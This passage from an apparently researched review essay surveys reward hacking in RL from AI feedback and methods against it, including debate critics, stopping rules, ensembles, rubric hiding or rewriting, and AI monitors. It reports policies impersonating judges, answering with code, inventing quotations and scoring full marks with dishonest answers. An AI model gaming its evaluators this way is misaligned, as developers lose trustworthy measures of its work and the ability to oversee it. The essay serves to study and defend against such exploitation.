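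Human criticisms are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict how well a criticism would match a human one. This predictor became less accurate as the critic changed during training if it was frozen, but stayed accurate if they kept updating it. An evaluator of evaluators can therefore go out of date, just as a policy's evaluator can.

They also trained a policy for 100 steps, using the finished critic to choose between the policy's responses. They trained a second policy with a critic that had learned only from right and wrong choices. Four AI judges preferred the first policy in 52 percent of comparisons on average and the second in 39 percent, with ties in the rest. Better evaluation of the critic thus improved the policy. But they did not track when either policy began to exploit its critic, and 100 steps may have been too few for that to happen.

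### A critic that trains with the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy and a critic at the same time using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One Gemini model played both roles, writing solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, read both and voted for or against the solution. If three-quarters of its votes favored the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

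Without the critic, the policy soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent for a policy trained with the correct answers.

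Part of the delay may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training would delay exploitation even if the critic had no effect, though it would not obviously raise the peak.

The critic had to be constrained as much as the policy. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, since its reward depended on defeating them. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar but less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism.

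A second set of runs weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster, and the critic began to invent quotations from the solutions. When the solver could rebut the critic, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the stronger judge without a rebuttal. An extra stage of argument can therefore compensate for a weaker judge, at least in mathematics.

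Not every critic helps. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, so the critic's continued training seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which did not test training, finds that a helpful critic must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Such a critic may be hard to train. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they used correct answers to train it as a judge, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the truth.

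### An experiment with two trained levels

No published experiment seems to have measured when exploitation begins across two or more trained levels of evaluation. Kenton and colleagues did not train their judge, and they report timing as a share of the run, which can't be converted into a number of scored attempts. Wang and colleagues built a longer chain of evaluation but did not track the policy's exploits over time.

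Researchers could fill the gap with programming problems that have hidden tests, which would supply the gold score. A small, frozen language model would stand in for the person, and would judge the programs in four arrangements:

1. The judge works alone.
2. An assistant that has already trained on the judge's verdicts helps it, and the assistant stays frozen.
3. The same assistant helps but continues to train alongside the policy.
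4. The assistant trains under a judge that already has help from another trained assistant, and then helps to judge the policy.

The learning rate and the number of scored responses per step should be the same throughout, so that slower training isn't mistaken for better evaluation. Before each run, the researchers would measure how many flawed programs the judge accepts with and without help. During the run, they would test a saved copy of the policy every five steps. They would define the onset of exploitation as the step at which the share of all programs that the judge accepts but that fail the hidden tests has risen by 10 percentage points.

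Suppose the assistant cuts undetected flaws from 10 to 2 percent. Under the multiplicative update, a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes about 8 steps, and a rise from 2 to 12 percent takes about 19. If onset came a little more than twice as late with the assistant, the result would match that update, and each further level would delay onset by only about 15 more steps. If onset came at least five times as late, the result would favor adding levels. If onset came earlier in the fourth arrangement than in the second, the extra trained level would have added more errors than it caught.

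The researchers would need many runs of each arrangement. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a Gemma policy, the policy exploited the judge in three of five runs that differed only in their random seeds.

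## Whether evaluators can be repaired as fast as they are exploited

The US Department of Labor took seven or eight years to replace the main performance measure for its job-training centers, and in the meantime the centers kept timing their files to raise their scores. A training team can replace a judge between training steps, or halt the run while it looks for the fault, but only once it knows that something is wrong.

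Suppose a developer notices an exploit once it appears in 5 percent of responses, and each training step adds 0.1 to its log-odds. The exploit would appear in half of responses 29 steps later. In the medical run with the weak judge, where a step took about four and a half minutes, 29 steps would take a little over two hours. Mahmoud and colleagues tested that policy every 25 steps, so a team on their schedule would get only one or two more sets of results in that time.

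### Stopping before quality falls

A developer who can't find the fault in an evaluator can still stop training before the fault does much harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop in environments small enough to analyze completely, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They gave an agent a proxy reward that differed from the true one and optimized the proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

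Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point, defined by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, so there is an angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

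Suppose the developer knows that the two arrows are at most θ degrees apart. Movement at more than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's arrow could then lower the true reward. She can recognize such movement because the proxy reward rises slowly for the distance covered. She should stop when

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

If θ is 30 degrees, she stops when the gain drops below half of the maximum rate. If θ is 6 degrees, she continues until it drops to about a tenth.

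This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall. If the real angle is larger than θ, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Estimating θ directly requires some trusted judgments of true quality, and for a large model the distances would also take a lot of work to estimate.

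Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs neither an angle nor a second judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and calculate it from the policy's own probabilities:

1. They put the rubric for a test question into the policy's prompt and have the policy write 10 answers. They do this for 300 questions.
2. They calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same answer without it.
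3. They subtract the first log-probability from the second, per word or word fragment, and average the results.

The gap is normally negative, because the answers are less probable without the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had read the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the score from the panel of three stronger judges peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or nearly the end.

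An error of 100 steps is about a fifth of the medical run, or more than seven hours of training. The developer can also see a peak only after the policy has passed it, and so has to keep saved copies to return to. More seriously, the signal tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, including its faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end, although the panel preferred the untrained policy when it judged without a rubric.

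### KL penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty restrains the policy whether or not anyone has noticed an exploit. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the developer still has to guess where quality peaks to choose the right penalty.

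Training several reward models offers a different kind of protection, because a response that exploits one may not exploit the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They compared three ways of combining the five scores.

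Suppose four of the models give an exploit 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give an honest response 2.5.

| Combined score | Exploit | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest of the five | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

Averaging rewards the exploit, while the two cautious rules reject it. When Coste and colleagues chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules produced no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

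If all five models gave the exploit 7 points, it would win under every rule. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE* that reward models trained on the same data share systematic errors on unfamiliar responses, which an ensemble alone can't correct. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. An ensemble therefore protects well against one model's errors but poorly against mistakes in the shared training data. Using different data may not be enough either, since Zhou's judges came from three developers and still increasingly accepted the same wrong answers.

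### Hiding criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a random part of each rubric at every step and scored all the policy's answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on outside benchmarks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score.

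In the untreated medical run with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The table gives gold scores for the largest model, in percent.

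| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, runs with hidden criteria still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks by step 600. The peaks were about as high with and without hidden criteria, so the treatment mainly helps a developer who trains too long and would have done little for one who knew when to stop.

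Knowing when to stop training requires a better judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. In a run that scores 2,000 responses per step, having the more expensive judge grade 1,000 responses every 20 steps would raise the cost of judging by about half. Having it grade every response would multiply the cost by about 20.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has an even chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight, and the trick still earns reward the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and hid each group together. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. When they repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions,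 hiding half of the criteria individually gave a late gold score of 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, against 23.2 for the untreated run. In the first pair of runs, hiding groups did slightly worse than hiding single criteria. The science gains for the largest model are too large to attribute to this kind of variation between runs, but the smaller gains might be chance.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

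Random hiding affects good and bad criteria alike. CARE, Li and colleagues' method, tries to find the criterion that the policy is exploiting and change it. GPT-4.1 first writes a good reference answer to each training prompt. During training, an AI judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the judge finds that the policy exploited a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks the prohibition gets no reward. If it finds no exploit, it writes a sharper criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

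One user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy returned Python code. After comparing the code with the reference, the judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script and not a program.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against exploits delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at the end and reached 47 percent. The test may favor CARE because GPT-4.1 wrote both the reference answers and the comparison answers, although on different prompts. But the CARE model also beat the other trained versions on three outside benchmarks.

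The reference answers help the judge recognize that something is wrong. With them, its decisions about exploits agreed with stronger AI judges 95 percent of the time and with people 99 percent of the time, compared with 65 and 67 percent without them. On two of the three benchmarks, a policy trained with the less reliable repairs made without reference answers did worse than one trained on the fixed rubric, so quickly repairing the wrong criterion can be worse than making no repair.

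CARE's repairs also take effect more slowly than they appear to, because a rewritten rubric affects the policy only when training returns to the same prompt. With 9,000 prompts and 96 prompts per step, that takes about 94 steps. Under the multiplicative update, an exploit that starts in 1 percent of responses could spread to half of them in 46 steps. A developer could shorten the delay by adding each new criterion to the rubric of every prompt open to the same exploit, but a mistaken criterion would then affect all of those prompts.

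### Attacking the rubric before training

A team can also look for an evaluator's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, RubricArmor, that alternates attacks and repairs for up to seven rounds. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but contains a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model approves the change.

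The hardened rubrics picked the better of two answers 77 percent of the time, versus 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer, the figure was about 72 percent. Policies trained on the hardened rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the researchers didn't track how proxy and gold scores changed during that training, and they call their evidence about reward hacking indirect. The attacker also gets only a few attempts per prompt, whereas a policy gets many thousands over a training run and can combine what it learns from different prompts.

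*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on tasks where the evidence supplied can't support the answer demanded. One task demanded a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence gave none. A generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that no estimate was possible scored 36.

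Across 150 such tasks, attackers exploited rubrics written by eleven models between 8 and 26 percent of the time, and the strongest models generally wrote the most robust rubrics. Qin and colleagues also wrote rubrics from a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim, and attackers exploited none of these on 45 especially hard tasks. A rubric can withstand this kind of attack if its author knows in advance where the trap is. This is encouraging for rubric writing, but it doesn't show much about how fast evaluators can be repaired, since the difficulty is finding the trap.

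The measured rate also depended heavily on the model that checked whether an answer was dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33, 76 and 67 percent with three different checkers. A developer who changed checkers between two measurements could mistake the difference for a successful repair. Qin and colleagues mention EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, which adapt rubrics or evaluators while the policy trains. The same caution applies to any improvement such methods show.

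### A proposal modeled on courts

Millidge has proposed a more elaborate system, which he compares to a court. He calls it speculative and reports no experiments with it. It would work roughly as follows:

- **Appeals.** The policy can suspend an impossible task or challenge a faulty judge, but it has to supply evidence that others can check, such as proof that a file is missing. It also states the probability that its appeal will succeed.
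- **Confessions.** After finishing a task, the policy reports any exploits it used and estimates how likely the judge was to have noticed them. Developers reward this report separately, so that confessing doesn't cost the policy its reward for the task.
- **An archive.** The judge can consult a record of past exploits and design new tests from it. The policy can't see the record.
- **Audits.** A more expensive judge examines cases where the confession and the first judge disagree, plus a random sample of cases where both report nothing. People decide the hardest cases.

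Developers would score the stated probabilities with a rule such as the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If an appeal has a 20 percent chance of success, the average penalty is 0.65 for claiming 90 percent and 0.16 for claiming 20 percent, so exaggerating worsens the expected score.

The random audits are probably the most useful part, because they could catch what every routine check misses. But the auditor has to read enough responses to find an exploit while it is still rare, and has to recognize it when they see it.

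Millidge acknowledges that the second judge can be wrong too, and that the policy and the judge may come to share a blind spot. He warns that training the policy to predict what the judge will miss could teach it where to cheat. The basic problem, in his view, is the shortage of human judgments. Appeals and confessions could help direct those judgments to the cases that need them most, but they don't create more of them.

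### When the policy adapts to the repair

Repairing the evaluator also changes what the policy learns next. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies adapt to each other during training and often stabilize blind spots instead of removing them. Some of the experiments fit this view. In Li and colleagues' runs, general criteria against exploits helped for about 120 steps but were not enough after that. A version of CARE that only sharpened criteria, and never repaired exploited ones, peaked around step 200 and then declined.

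Other evidence suggests that the errors needing repair change slowly. The mix of the weak judge's errors barely changed during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix for the strong judge, which made about a seventh as many errors. In about a third of the 53,447 errors they sorted, the judge accepted a response that met only one part of a two-part requirement. Someone could split such requirements into separate criteria once, before training starts. But nobody repaired the judge during those runs, so they can't show whether the policy would have turned to other errors.

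How long a repair lasts depends on how rare the next exploit is. Suppose an evaluator has three weaknesses, which the policy initially exploits in 1 of 100, 1 of 10,000 and 1 of 1,000,000 responses. The developer closes each weakness when its exploit reaches half of the responses, and the policy drops that exploit at once. Under the multiplicative update, the developer needs a new repair every 46 steps. Under the plain softmax update, each repair lasts about a hundred times as long as the one before. Lyu and colleagues' runs looked more like the softmax pattern, but they included no repairs.

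Measuring these intervals would show whether repair keeps pace with exploitation. Researchers could extend the medical run with the weak judge to ten times its length, which would take about two weeks on the same hardware. One policy would train with an unchanged rubric, a second with half of the criteria hidden at random, and a third with a rubric that an AI monitor rewrites whenever it finds an exploit. Clinicians and a stronger judge would grade samples from all three. The monitor would not see those grades, because grades that guide the repairs become another target. For each exploit, the researchers would record when it began to spread, when the monitor reported it, when the new rubric took effect and when the exploit disappeared.

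Repair would be keeping pace if the gold score stayed near its peak and each exploit disappeared before it became common, even late in the run. Shrinking intervals between exploits would be a sign that it was falling behind. Another sign would be a drop in the monitor's reports while the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened, since the policy would then be using exploits that the monitor can't detect. The researchers would also have to test each new rubric on a fixed set of honest answers, because a monitor can prevent exploits by rejecting almost every answer.

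Researchers would need several runs of each kind, because Yang and colleagues' repeated medical run differed from the first by three points. They should also repeat the experiment with a much larger policy and the same monitor. If exploits then appeared sooner or the monitor missed more of them, developers would have to improve the monitor along with the policy, and one successful run would be weak evidence that the next would succeed.
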